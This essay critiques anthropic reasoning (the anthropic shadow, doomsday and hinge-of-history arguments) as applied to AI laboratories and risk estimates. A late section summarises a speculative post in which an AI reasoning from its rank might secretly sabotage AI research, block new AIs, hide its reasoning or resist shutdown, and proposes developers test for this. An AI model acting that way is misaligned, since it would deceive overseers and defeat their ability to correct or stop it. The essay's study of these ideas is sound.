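Thomas's argument depends on the premise that a person's confidence in an event should match its known chance. This is uncontroversial for an ordinary coin toss, but disputed when the result affects how many people exist.

Suppose a fair coin creates ten people if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails, with Jacob among them either way. Jacob has forgotten everything about himself except that he is one of these people. If he gives heads a probability of 1/2, learning that he is Jacob raises the odds of heads to 10 to 1, because he had a one in ten chance of being Jacob on heads and a one in a hundred chance on tails. His probability for heads can therefore match the coin's known chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. On SIA, it matches afterwards. Being one of these people favours tails by 10 to 1, and learning that he is Jacob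 brings him back to even odds.

Thomas thinks people's credences should match the chance once they know who they are, and he isn't much concerned about what this implies for someone with such complete amnesia that they don't. He thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chances depended on how many people a coin toss later produces. A supporter of SSA can insist that credences match the chance before people know who they are. Eruptions affect how many people live, so on that view Jill shouldn't treat them like coin tosses, and step 3 of the argument fails.

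However, this objection does not bring back the anthropic shadow. The correction it requires comes from the total number of observers, as in the doomsday argument, and applies to Jill as much as to Jack, even though Jill could have observed a fatal eruption.

A critic could also reject step 4 by denying that Jack was equally likely to be either person whatever the value of P. Some philosophers allow people a wide choice of starting probabilities, so Jack could choose ones that make being Jack a sign of danger. Thomas argues elsewhere that this choice is irrational. Even if it is rational, Jill could make the same choice about being Jill, so the objection gives no reason to think that survivors in particular are biased.

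### Many planets and a narrow reference class

The shadow does appear under two further assumptions. The first is that a vast number of planets are inhabited, all with the same unknown P. Some of them will then reach the eleventh period whether P is high or low, so the fact that somebody has survived that long is not evidence about P. The same reasoning explains why life on Earth is weak evidence that life arises easily.

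The other assumption concerns the reference class. Suppose each planet has one person per period until life there ends. Someone in the eleventh period finds a single eruption in the past, with Q still at 0.1. What this person should conclude depends on the rule they follow:

| Rule | Favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | P = 1/11 | 72 to 1 |
| SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class | P = 1/11 | 7.8 to 1 |
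| SSA, with only people in the eleventh period in the class | P = 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |

Only the last rule produces a shadow, because it treats the person as certain to have lived in the eleventh period and so leaves out how few dangerous planets get that far (about 1 in 700, compared with 39% of the safe ones). The result in the middle row is weaker, again because of the number of observers. If P is low, many more people live in other periods, so finding oneself in the eleventh is less likely.

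It is hard to see why anyone should choose the last reference class, or how to define it outside a toy model. The people at "the same point in history" as us might be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or those living 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak, and using these different groups would give different answers. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom himself treats insensitivity to the choice of reference class as a mark of a scientifically respectable argument. He faults the doomsday argument for lacking it, and the anthropic shadow argument seems to lack it too.

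Without the many planets, a defender of the anthropic shadow would have to say that we should never be surprised to exist, however unlikely our survival was. This has odd consequences. Suppose a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger once and survives. If the player learns nothing from surviving, they should be indifferent between keeping the gun for a second round and swapping it. But a player who plans to keep the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to swap has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

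### Planning before the danger starts

The gun example suggests asking what plan someone would make before the danger began, a test that doesn't require choosing between SSA and SIA.

A hypothetical forecasting game uses a coin marked 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The coin has a 50% chance of being fair and otherwise always lands on 0. If it ever lands on 1, the player dies. Before each toss, the player states a probability *p* that it will land on 1, and a charity receives 1,000 × (1 − (*p* − *x*)²) dollars, where *x* is the result. The player cares only about the charity, which gets its money whether or not the player survives.

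Suppose the coin has landed on 0 seven times. Under the anthropic shadow argument, the player has learned nothing because they could not have observed anything else, so *p* should still be 1/4. But suppose the player had to write down a plan before the first toss. A fair coin lands on 0 seven times in a row with a probability of only 1/128, so the player would earn the charity the most by planning to state 1/258 after seven zeros. Planning to state 1/4 instead would cost the charity about $30 in expectation on the next toss alone.

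So someone who believed in the anthropic shadow would decide before the game not to use it during the game. Reasoning with this defect is usually called "reflectively inconsistent". The argument is quite general. If the player became permanently unable to act instead of dying, and everything the player values turned out the same, the best plan would not change, because the player does nothing after that point in either version. But in the new version the player always survives, so there is no anthropic shadow.

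One objection uses two coins. Suppose the player dies only if both land on 1, and each coin has an even chance of being fair or of always landing on 0. The player can see only the first coin. If it has never landed on 1, the odds that the hidden coin is fair are still even, however many rounds the player has survived. The player has learned nothing about the hidden coin because they would have survived however it landed. This looks like an anthropic shadow, but the risk of death doesn't cause it, since the player would learn just as little if two 1s won a diamond instead of killing them. If the first coin had landed on 1 seven times and the player had survived each time, the odds would be 128 to 1 that the hidden coin always lands on 0.

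Another objection uses a thought experiment about a particle collider that might destroy the world. Physicists try to switch it on ten times, and an accident stops them each time. Suppose ordinary accidents stop one attempt in ten. By shadow reasoning, survivors were certain to see ten accidents if the collider is fatal, but had only a 1 in 10 billion chance of seeing them if it is harmless. The failures would then be overwhelming evidence that the collider is fatal.

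But ten accidents in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion whether or not the collider is dangerous, since they happen before it has done anything, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The failures do suggest a common cause, such as a saboteur or an incompetent maintenance company. Even if the prior chance of a saboteur who would stop every attempt was only one in a million, that explanation would now be about 10,000 times as likely as coincidence. If there is such a saboteur, the failures should also continue. It would be stranger if accidents became more common as the collider's energy rose, but that would still be evidence mainly about what was causing them.

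The planning test applies only to people who existed before the danger did, and nobody could have made a plan before the first asteroid threatened the Earth. Someone could therefore reject the anthropic shadow for games with coins and still believe in it for the geological record. The staff of an AI laboratory cannot make the same exception for their own case, because they were alive before their first model and could have written down in advance how they would respond to each possible record.

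### A shadow from the future

Some people have extended the idea from past catastrophes to future ones. akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, starts from the "strong" version of SSA, under which you reason as if your present moment were randomly drawn from all the moments that observers experience, past, present and future. Worlds that survive contain far more of these moments than worlds that die, so he concludes that we probably live in a surviving one.

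He then adds the common beliefs that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon, is dangerous, and is hard to make safe. If all of these are true and we survive, something probably delays its arrival. He therefore takes seriously the possibility of a catastrophe short of extinction before the early 2030s. His main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a biological attack that people blame on AI. He guesses that a conventional war would delay the technology by perhaps five years, and a nuclear one by several decades.

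akarlin presents this as a hypothesis and lists ways it could fail. The sampling assumption might be false. AI might turn out to be safe by default, or to be many decades away. Or most worlds that survive might be ones that built it quickly and got away with it.

In reply to the essay, a commenter called Ape in the coat said that it gives a new name to a magical force that protects civilisation, and that nobody would take the claim seriously if it invoked the power of the soul. Another commenter, avturchin, defended selection effects by pointing out that the Earth came close to freezing over or overheating several times but always recovered. Ape in the coat answered that selection effects explain the recoveries no better than divine intervention does. avturchin also doubted the predicted delay, because he thought a war would have to hold civilisation near its present level for something like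 a thousand years to make enough difference to the number of observers.

Suppose half of all worlds end in 2030 and half go on to contain trillions of people. Both kinds have the same number of people in 2025, so the size of the later population gives someone who knows it is 2025 no reason to expect to be in the surviving half. If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, the case for optimism is even weaker, because living as early as 2025 would be unusual in a long-lived world. The essay's argument works only if future people simulate or remember our period so often that most moments like ours happen inside those recreations. The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is much larger than any in the original paper.

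The conclusion would also be a poor basis for policy even if it were true. A government that expected some disaster to stop dangerous AI in time would have less reason to stop it deliberately.

### A laboratory with incidents and no extinction

Suppose a laboratory has built twenty models, five of which caused serious incidents, and that each incident had some chance of escalating until it killed everyone. The observed rate of incidents is 5 in 20, or 25%. Someone who believed in the shadow would correct this upwards by asking what true rate would make survivors expect to see 25%. With *f* for the observed rate, the answer is

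*f* / (Q + (1 − Q)*f*)

The corrected rate is 40% if each incident had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and 25.2% if each had a 1% chance. So the dispute over the shadow matters in practice only for incidents that were very likely to end in extinction. Only an extreme view would give any of the 2026 break-ins by AI models even a 1% chance of ending humanity. Someone who accepts the whole argument of the 2010 paper should therefore leave the incident rate almost unchanged.

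The shadow matters more when the question is how deadly the incidents are. Suppose an employee of the laboratory starts with even odds that each serious incident has a 50% chance of killing everyone on Earth or that each has a 1% chance. Five incidents have happened, and everyone is alive. An observer on a self-sufficient Mars colony that would survive any outcome has the same files and started with the same odds.

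The observer reasons that surviving five incidents has a probability of about 3% if they are very deadly and 95% if they are not. Survival therefore favours the safer possibility by 30 to 1, and the observer puts the chance that the next incident kills everyone on Earth at 2.6%. If the employee refuses to count survival as evidence, the employee's estimate is 25.5%, about ten times as high. No fact about the laboratory explains the difference. The employee could cite only being on Earth, which the observer already knew.

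Whether they agree depends on how the observer came to study this laboratory. If the observer had followed it since it opened, its survival is good evidence. If the observer searched a thousand inhabited planets for a laboratory that had been through five incidents without killing everyone, survivorship bias makes its survival nearly worthless as evidence. The employee did not choose the laboratory this way, and would be in the same position as someone who did only if there were many planets and the narrow reference class were correct.

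Even if we reject the anthropic shadow, a short record of survival is weak evidence that the risk is low. The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to 200,000 years can also be applied to five. If very capable AI has existed for five years, the chance of having avoided extinction is below 1 in 10 only if the yearly risk was above about 37%, so the record is compatible with risks that nobody would accept. The record may also resemble the game with the hidden coin. If every incident so far stopped early for some unrelated reason, such as a model that had no use for further access, then nobody has learned whether the last safeguard works.

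Catastrophes that leave survivors cast no anthropic shadow. Even an event that killed nine people in ten would appear in the survivors' records, so people can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often disasters of that size happen. The same is true of a permanent loss of human control that left people alive. They might fail to notice it if AI systems concealed what had happened, but they could correct that error with better monitoring, not with a theory of observer selection.

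## The doomsday argument applied to the order of developers

A laboratory knows its place in the order of developers as well as its record. By the doomsday argument's reasoning, an early place suggests that few developers will follow. This could give the laboratory a reason to worry that has nothing to do with its models. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument but did not publish it, and John Leslie developed it in *The End of the World* (1996).

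### The argument about humanity

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* illustrates it with two possible futures. The steps are:

1. SSA is correct, with all the humans who will ever live as the reference class.
2. About 60 billion people were born before you.
3. If humanity dies out within a century, 200 billion people will ever have lived. If it survives and settles the galaxy, the total will be 200 trillion.
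4. Your chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second, so your rank favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1.
5. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and other threats suggests a 5% chance of early extinction, or odds of 1:19.

The new odds of early extinction are 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. Precautions would still be worth taking, because if they halved the original 5% risk, the chance of avoiding early extinction would double from 1.9% to 3.8%.

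The physicist J. Richard Gott published a simpler version in 1993, which assumes that you are observing something at a random point in its life. There is then a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so it should last for between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Turchin's draft paper *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* shows how much this estimate depends on the choice of units. If you count births instead of years, and 100 billion people have lived so far, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 2 trillion will ever live. A stable population of 10 billion with hundred-year lives would reach that total in about 20,000 years.

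### The fifth developer

Carter and Leslie were writing about people. Applying their argument to AI developers is new, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that either 10 or 1,000 developers will ever build systems of a given power, that the two totals are equally likely, and that your laboratory is the fifth to do so.

Under SSA with developers as the reference class, you had a 1 in 10 chance of being fifth in a short series and a 1 in 1,000 chance in a long one. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the probability of the short series rises from 50% to 99%. Any developer from the first to the tenth would get the same answer, because every rank within a given series is equally probable. If you had started 99% confident that the series would be long, you would end up about 50% confident.

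Gott's version does not require a list of possible totals for the number of developers. For the fifth developer, it implies a 50% chance that at most five more will follow and a 95% chance that fewer than 95 will.

SIA cancels the update, as it did in the dark rooms example. Your existence as a developer favours the long series by 100 to 1, and being fifth favours the short one by the same ratio.

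| | Probability of a short series before learning your rank | After learning you are fifth |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all developers in the class | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

You can check the 50% by counting. In 1,000 worlds, half with short series and half with long ones, each world has exactly one fifth developer, so half of all fifth developers are in short series. If they all bet at 99% on the short series, half of them lose.

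A supporter of SSA can count differently. Suppose every developer in those worlds predicts that the total will be less than 20 times its own rank. In a long series, the first 50 developers are wrong and the other 950 are right. In a short series, all ten are right. The prediction is right for 95% of all developers but for only half of those ranked fifth, and a laboratory that knows it is fifth should care about the second figure.

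SIA has its own problems, as Carlsmith's example of a million people showed, and it leads to a different doomsday argument when combined with the absence of visible aliens.

### If a coin decides

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) also rejects the doomsday argument, but without assuming SIA. It again relies on the premise that confidence should match known chances, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle. The main exception is when you have information about the outcome itself, such as having already seen how the coin landed.

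The principle must be applied carefully when people don't know who they are. In one of Thomas's examples, a fair coin decides which of the twins Carlos and Ramon goes into which of two dark sheds. Both then forget which twin they are. Each is certain that he is in "this shed", even though his chance of ending up there was one half. Applying the principle only to statements without words such as "I" and "this" could avoid the problem, but it would then cover only people who had no idea who or where they were, since nearly everyone else has evidence that includes such words.

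Thomas instead applies the principle to people whose evidence leaves them at most one position in each possible world. The fifth laboratory meets this condition, because a short series and a long series each have only one laboratory in fifth place. If the laboratory knows that the chance of a short series is one half, its confidence that the series is short should also be one half.

This is most persuasive when the event is still in the future. Suppose a government announces that after the tenth developer it will toss a fair coin to decide whether to license 990 more. Under SSA, the fifth developer should be 99% confident that the coin will land against licensing more, even though nobody has tossed it yet.

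The argument has stranger consequences if developers can influence how many developers there will be. Turchin describes a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which a powerful world government resolves to increase the population tenfold if some misfortune happens. By doomsday reasoning, the resolution makes the misfortune less likely, since the larger population would make people alive today unusually early. Ten laboratories could similarly agree to found 990 more if their next safety test fails. If the test had an even chance of failing before the agreement, that chance would fall to 1% under SSA. I think this is a good reason to reject SSA with developers as the reference class, since agreeing to found more laboratories doesn't make a model safer.

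No coin actually decides how many AI developers there will be. The even odds might only express ignorance about something already settled, such as whether the technology is too dangerous for a long series to be possible. The argument from known chances doesn't apply directly to that case, which Thomas discusses only briefly. SIA still gives 50%, and a supporter of SSA can still argue for 99%.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Turchin counted eight authors who had published in support of some form of the doomsday argument and eleven who had published against it, which he read as a 42% chance that the argument is valid. When he weighted the two sides by a measure of how often other researchers cite them, the figure rose to 74%. But he appears to have divided the opponents' total score by 20 instead of 11, and correcting this gives 62%. The sample is also subject to selection, as he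 partly acknowledges, because a famous paradox attracts people who want to refute it, while people who think it is not worth discussing don't publish on it.

### When a low number is evidence

Whichever rule one prefers, the calculation for developers treats a laboratory's rank as a random draw. But its founders know when they started, so they were never ignorant of its place in the order. Moreover, a company that began with the money and computer chips of 2021 could not have been the seven-hundredth developer decades later.

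A defender could reply that SSA doesn't require a lottery, since it was sensible for the prisoners in the painted cells to bet on blue even though nobody had shuffled them. But those prisoners didn't know the colour of their cells. Founders already know their company was fifth, so they would have to imagine forgetting the date and their company's history, decide what they would believe in that state, and then update on being fifth.

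Commenters on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong post, explored the problem using the example of a shop that gives each customer a numbered ticket. A customer arrives a couple of hours after opening and takes ticket 20. Customers are arriving faster and faster, and he doesn't know when the shop closes. The commenters asked whether he should expect it to close soon because his number would otherwise be strangely low.

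One reply to the doomsday argument described a town where a visitor should take a low ticket number as evidence that a shop will close soon. Half the town's shops close at the end of each working day, and the other half stay open around the clock until they go out of business. Ticket numbers restart at 1 whenever a shop reopens. A visitor who walks into a random shop and gets ticket 20 has probably found one that closes daily. As an illustration, suppose a shop that closes daily hands out 100 tickets before it closes, and one that stays open hands out 100,000. If the visitor is equally likely to get any of a shop's tickets, ticket 20 is 1,000 times as likely to come from a shop that closes daily, while ticket 43,242 could only come from one that stays open.

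The visitor can draw this conclusion because she knows what kinds of shop exist and how common each kind is, and because her arrival does not depend on how long the shop has been open. Neither condition holds for an AI laboratory. Nobody has a record of how many developers built very capable AI on other occasions, and founders enter the industry when they do because of the state of the technology. Similarly, a customer who queued before the shop opened would learn nothing about closing time from holding ticket 5.

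The discussion also raised the possibility that, if most customers could have come earlier, they know a good reason to come late, such as a chilli that gets stronger the longer it cooks. Companies may similarly be waiting for cheaper chips, or for the leaders' methods to become public. If so, being fifth could be a sign that many will follow. A laboratory should count "we are fifth" and "the industry still has few developers" as evidence only once, because they are nearly the same fact.

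An outsider can sometimes use a company's rank as the visitor uses the ticket. Suppose an investor has a list of 100 completed industries, 50 with 10 companies each and 50 with 1,000 each. If she picks an industry at random, then picks a random company within it, and the company was fifth, she can be 99% confident that the industry was small. If she instead picks a fifth company at random from a single list of all 50,500 companies, the probability is only 50%, because the list contains 50 fifth companies from small industries and 50 from large ones. Garisto's prison example has the same structure, but the founders of an AI laboratory did not find their company by either kind of random selection.

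The post itself objects that the doomsday argument tacitly relies on random sampling where it needs a justified prior. This objection seems right for laboratories, because the assumption of a random draw contributes a factor of 100 to the calculation and nothing known about how laboratories come into existence supports it.

### Counting something other than developers

Even with random draws, the fifth laboratory's staff have to decide what to count. They could count developers, employees or customers, or only developers that resemble their own. The table uses the same even prior odds and SSA throughout. It applies when the person or company doing the reasoning has a rank low enough to occur in either series.

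| Reference class | Members if the series is short | Members if it is long | Probability that it is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Developers with no working system to copy | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Developers who wonder why they are early | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Employees | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Customers | 8 billion | 2 billion | 20% |

The figures for employees assume that ten large laboratories would employ 10,000 people each, and a thousand small ones 100 each. The last row assumes that the short series ends with one company serving the whole world, and that the thousand small laboratories serve more specialised markets. An employee and a customer of the same laboratory could then disagree about how long the series will be, even if they knew the same things about AI.

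Another choice is whether to count developers elsewhere in the universe. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* notes that the argument fails if there are many alien civilisations and the reference class includes their members. For example, if other planets have a million developers in total, the class has 1,000,010 members if Earth's series is short and 1,001,000 if it is long. The likelihood ratio drops from 100 to about 1.001. This assumes that the length of Earth's series is independent of the lengths on other planets. If a common cause makes the series short on every planet or long on every planet, the ratio returns to 100. Turchin discusses a "universal" doomsday argument of this type, by Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin, which suggests paying more attention to dangers that would threaten any civilisation.

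Turchin applies the doomsday argument to AI research. He dates the field's start to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and treats 2016, when he first wrote about the idea, as a random moment in its lifetime. Sixty years had passed by then, so he gives an even chance that the research will end by 2076, either because AGI arrives or for some other reason.

A comment on the forum question *Greatest Lower Bound for AGI* makes the same calculation two years later, then treats the writer as a random AI researcher instead of the date as a random year. If the field doubles every five years, about half of everyone who has ever worked in it joined during the last five. Most researchers in such a field therefore work near its end, whenever that comes. The comment concludes that the field has about a 50% chance of ending within one doubling and a 75% chance of ending within two. Counting researchers instead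 of years moves the date by which the field has a 50% chance of ending from 2080 to 2023.

AI research did not end by 2023, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast that had an even chance of being wrong. One reply objected that the method "proves too much", because it would give roughly the same date for any future event that ends something begun in the last century. Another noted that the calculation gives only a likelihood, which must still be combined with a prior. I would add that for anything growing exponentially, the median forecast of the time remaining is the doubling time of whatever is counted. If a laboratory's total number of employees doubles every year and its total number of conversations with customers doubles every six months, the method gives an even chance of an end within a year when counting employees, but within six months when counting conversations.

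Turchin thinks the natural reference class is people who think about the doomsday argument, since animals and most humans never do. He dates this group from 1993, when Gott's paper appeared. It was 25 years old when he wrote in 2018, so it has an even chance of disappearing by 2043. Looking for signs of decline, he found that monthly Google searches for the argument had fallen from about 16 in 2008 to 7 in 2017, but the number of scholarly articles had held fairly steady at around 20 every six years. The group could end without any disaster if people lost interest or somebody found an obvious refutation.

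He also acknowledges that this choice may exclude people who live later, because they won't be surprised by being early and so will think about the argument differently. The third row of the table applies this to laboratories. If only the first ten developers ever ask why they are early, the class has ten members whether or not 990 more developers follow, so the fifth developer can't infer from its position whether they will.

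*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody on the writer Gwern's website, takes the freedom of choice further. LessWrong had existed for 16 years, and people had mentioned the doomsday argument there 44 times. Gwern therefore expects another 44 mentions over the next 16 years, until 2041, and concludes that AI will take a long time and we can all relax. Gwern attributes the close match with Turchin's 2043 to "divine benevolence".

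The joke includes a serious point about sampling. Gwern says the first person to reply to the post can't extend the argument, because the post prompted the reply and so the reply's timing is not random. Turchin says the same of Carter, who was bound to be the first person to think about the doomsday argument because he invented it. A company that creates an industry is likewise bound to be the first in it. The fifth company's position is similarly non-random if the company exists because its founders left one of the first four.

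### What would end a short series

The word "doomsday" comes from assuming that the class ends because its members die. Turchin argues that, whatever reference class one chooses, the argument can predict only the end of that class. The class of humans, for example, might end because humans had become something else. The class of AI developers could end in much more ordinary ways. Governments could ban further development. One company could buy the others or set prices too low for them to compete. A dominant AI system could make new developers unnecessary, or the technology could stop being profitable.

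Suppose the 50% prior for a short series consists of a 10% chance that a catastrophe ends it and a 40% chance that something else does, and that a long series would involve no catastrophe. Under SSA, the fifth developer's rank raises the probability of a short series to 99%. The rank is equally probable whatever ends the series after ten developers, so catastrophe still accounts for one-fifth of the 99%. The probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 10% to about 20%, not to 99%.

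A short series could even mean a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that each developer in a long series has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills many people but does not stop the others. Over a thousand developers, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Before considering its rank, the laboratory would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 42%, the average of 20% for a short series and 63% for a long one. After becoming 99% confident that the series is short, it would lower its estimate to about 20%.

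A laboratory therefore can't use the doomsday argument alone to decide whether to be more or less afraid. It also needs a view of what short and long series of developers are like, based on evidence about politics, markets and AI systems. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a related argument that starts from people's influence instead of their rank.

### AI systems that reason from their own rank

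An AI system could apply the argument to itself. A speculative LessWrong post from 2025, *How will an AGI/ASI treat its position in the sequence of observers?*, considers what might happen if one did. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

If the system accepts SSA and includes only AIs in its reference class, it should be 95% confident that the total number of AIs will be less than 20 times the number so far. If the number of AIs keeps doubling, it will reach that limit in just over four doublings, and each doubling has about a 50% chance of being the last. With a doubling every six months, the system would expect AIs to stop appearing within about two years. People who accept SSA can avoid this conclusion by leaving digital minds out of their reference class, but an AI system can hardly leave itself out. If it includes both humans and AIs, it may predict that both will soon end,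 because AIs will eventually outnumber humans.

The post warns about what such a system would do next. A system that wanted to survive might treat other AIs as using up a limited supply of future observers and try to stop people from building them. One that wanted to help humanity might conclude that extinction was near and take extreme measures, such as imposing lockdowns against undetected diseases or secretly sabotaging AI research. Either might hide its reasoning. Under SIA, the system would not expect an early end, but it might favor theories that imply an extremely large number of observers, including the theory that microbes are conscious.

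The post offers no evidence that any existing system reasons this way, and the argument is no stronger for AIs than for laboratories. Deciding what to count is harder for AIs, since "one AI" could mean a model, a running copy of it or a single conversation, and the number of each grows at a different rate. It is also unclear whether any of these is an observer. Treating future observers as a limited supply is a further mistake, because a low rank is at best evidence about how many AIs will exist, and destroying some of them would not give the others longer to live.

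A system could still act on a bad argument, particularly one that appears often in its training data. According to the post, if AIs become very numerous, the early ones that use SSA will underestimate how many will follow, while most of the later ones will be roughly right. Developers would therefore be most likely to see this error in their first very capable systems. They could test for it by telling a model that it is among the first of its kind and checking whether that changes its forecasts or its willingness to accept shutdown.

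## Whether an unusually influential position is evidence of doom or simulation

People at an early AI laboratory can find their position strange because of its potential influence, as well as its place in the order of developers. If very capable AI determines how the rest of history goes, a few thousand people now alive may influence the future more than nearly anybody else who will ever live. That seems too improbable to be a coincidence, and people have variously concluded that there is little history left to influence, that the influence is an illusion, or that the situation is a simulation.

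### Importance instead of birth order

Mogensen starts from a view that Carl Sagan called "the time of perils" and Derek Parfit called "the hinge of history". On this view, humanity has recently become able to destroy itself. If it survives the next few centuries, it can spread to other planets, and the risk of extinction will then stay tiny for a very long time. People alive now have some chance of changing the outcome. Earlier generations could do so only by accident, since they couldn't foresee where their choices would lead, and later ones will have much less at stake.

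He measures a person's importance by the most consequential thing they could do. This means estimating how much each possible action would change the total value of history, for better or worse, averaged over its possible results. Someone who could have prevented extinction but never tried is therefore still important, and so is a laboratory that could cause extinction by accident.

Suppose 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and 100 trillion if it doesn't. Suppose also that the 10 billion people who live through the time of perils are the most important in either case. They make up 10% of all people if extinction comes soon and 0.01% if it doesn't. Under SSA, finding yourself among them therefore favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1, which would raise a 5% estimate of that risk to about 98%.

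In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Harris notes that the size of the important group makes no difference. If the group is 10,000 people at early AI laboratories instead of 10 billion people, the ratio is still 1,000 to 1. A founder therefore gets no more evidence of doom from being in the smaller group than a bus driver does from being alive today.

The ratio depends on the group being the same size in both futures. If a long history contained 100 periods as decisive as ours, with 10 billion people in each, the important people would make up 1% of everyone in it. The ratio would fall to 10, and the 5% estimate would rise only to about 34%.

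### Whether importance adds anything to location

This is the same arithmetic as in the argument from birth rank, which Mogensen rejects. He thinks his own version avoids its flaw.

The usual reply to the argument from birth rank is that SIA cancels it, but SIA also has an implausible consequence. In an example of Bostrom's, physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two theories. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and SIA makes it a trillion times as likely. Mogensen replies that the philosopher has overlooked her evidence that she is here now. Exactly one person occupies this place and time on either theory, so under SSA she was a trillion times less likely to be that person if the larger theory is true, which cancels the advantage SIA gave it.

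For the future of humanity, his reasoning then goes as follows:

1. SIA favours a long future by 1,000 to 1.
2. You know that you are here now, in a spot that one person occupies whether the future is short or long. This favours a short future by 1,000 to 1 and cancels step 1.
3. Step 2 already implies that you were born before anyone who exists only if the future is long. Learning your exact birth rank adds nothing, so the argument from birth rank fails.
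4. Being here now doesn't imply that you are unusually important. Learning that you are is new evidence, which favours a short future by 1,000 to 1, and nothing remains to cancel it.

Step 4 appears to be a mistake, even on Mogensen's own numbers. After step 2, you know that you are one of the first 100 billion people. The same ten billion of them are important whether the future is short or long, so your chance of being important is 10% either way, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Mogensen is right that your location doesn't imply that you are important, but knowing your location can still make your importance uninformative about how long the future will be.

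| What you take into account | Mogensen's ratio (short to long) | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Your existence, under SIA | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| You are here now | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| You are unusually important | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| All three | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Mogensen accepts that the order of discovery matters in his account. If you learned of your importance first, that would cancel SIA's boost, and your location would then become the evidence of doom. But the order in which you learn two facts shouldn't change what they jointly support. In his account, each fact contributes its full factor of 1,000 whichever comes first, as if the two were independent.

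Without SIA, the 98% figure still follows from importance, just as it does from birth rank. So importance is a reason to expect early extinction only for people who would accept the original doomsday argument anyway.

For those who do accept it, Mogensen looks for a less gloomy way that our position could be ordinary. If the danger never falls, everyone who ever lives faces about as much of it as we do, but at a constant 15% risk per century, humanity would have a better than even chance of dying out within 450 years and a 99% chance within 3,000. If the danger falls and then rises again when the stars burn out, today's level of risk would be about average, but people alive now would still be unusually important because far more future lives would depend on surviving today's danger than the later one.

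Mogensen's remaining suggestion is that we have almost no power over the outcome, like a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid fall. Most people in a long history would be about as powerless, so our position would not be surprising. He leans towards this answer but says he doesn't know whether it is right.

### How low should the prior be?

The philosopher William MacAskill is the best-known defender of the argument that we should doubt we live at the "hinge of history", the most influential time, because the prior probability is low. In the simplest version, humanity lasts a million centuries, one of which is the most influential. The prior chance that it is ours is one in a million. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it isn't would raise this only to about 1 in 1,000.

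Much of the disagreement is about the prior probability that a given century is the most influential one. An obvious objection to giving every century the same prior is that early decisions can have wider effects. A decision made while everyone lives on one planet can affect everyone who comes later, while one made after humanity has spread across the galaxy may affect only a small part of it. If history lasts a million centuries and there is a 50% chance that the most influential one falls in the first 1%, each early century gets a prior of 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times the uniform prior.

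We can also treat the hinge as an event that hasn't happened yet and use the same rule as for a run of safe models. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. With a uniform prior over the chance per century, the probability that the hinge comes in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. If we count births instead, with 100 billion people born so far and 10 billion in the coming century, the probability is about 1 in 11.

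| How to set the prior | Chance that this century is the hinge |
|---|---|
| All of a million centuries equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half the probability on the first 1% of history | 1 in 20,000 |
| An event that hasn't happened yet, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 |
| An event that hasn't happened yet, counting births | 1 in 11 |

The last two rows assume that no earlier time was the hinge. Someone who thinks the invention of farming settled most of what followed would disagree. The rows also depend on which unit is counted, as Gott's forecasts did. Counting births seems more reasonable than counting centuries if more people means more inventions, but that is a judgement about history and doesn't follow from probability theory.

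It also isn't clear how much a low prior matters. Someone can reasonably believe a newspaper that shows they won a lottery at odds of a million to one, because newspapers rarely misprint the winning number. Beliefs about living at a turning point are much less reliable. If people in one century out of ten wrongly think theirs is the turning point, a million centuries with only one real turning point will produce about 100,000 false alarms.

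An early AI developer would therefore need evidence that people in other centuries don't have. A general sense that everything is changing isn't enough, because people also had it during many wars and religious revivals. The arrival of the first machines more capable than people would be better evidence, because it can happen only once. If only ten centuries in a million have evidence that good, and the hinge is one of them, a century with such evidence has a one in ten chance of being the hinge. The case then depends mostly on whether the machines really are that capable, which developers can test.

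### Involvement in AI as a sign of simulation

The simulation inference builds on an older argument by Bostrom. Unless nearly all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or nearly all choose not to, simulated people will vastly outnumber the rest, and we are probably among them. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a post on LessWrong, adds a claim about who in particular should suspect this. It depends on two probabilities:

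- The probability of being involved in early AI, if you don't live in a simulation, is very low.
- The probability of being involved in early AI, if you do live in a simulation, is high.

To support the first, the post imagines a soul about to wake up in the body of one of the 100 billion people who have lived so far. It finds itself among the first 1,000 people trying to influence the creation of a superintelligent AI. The chance of that is 1 in 100 million.

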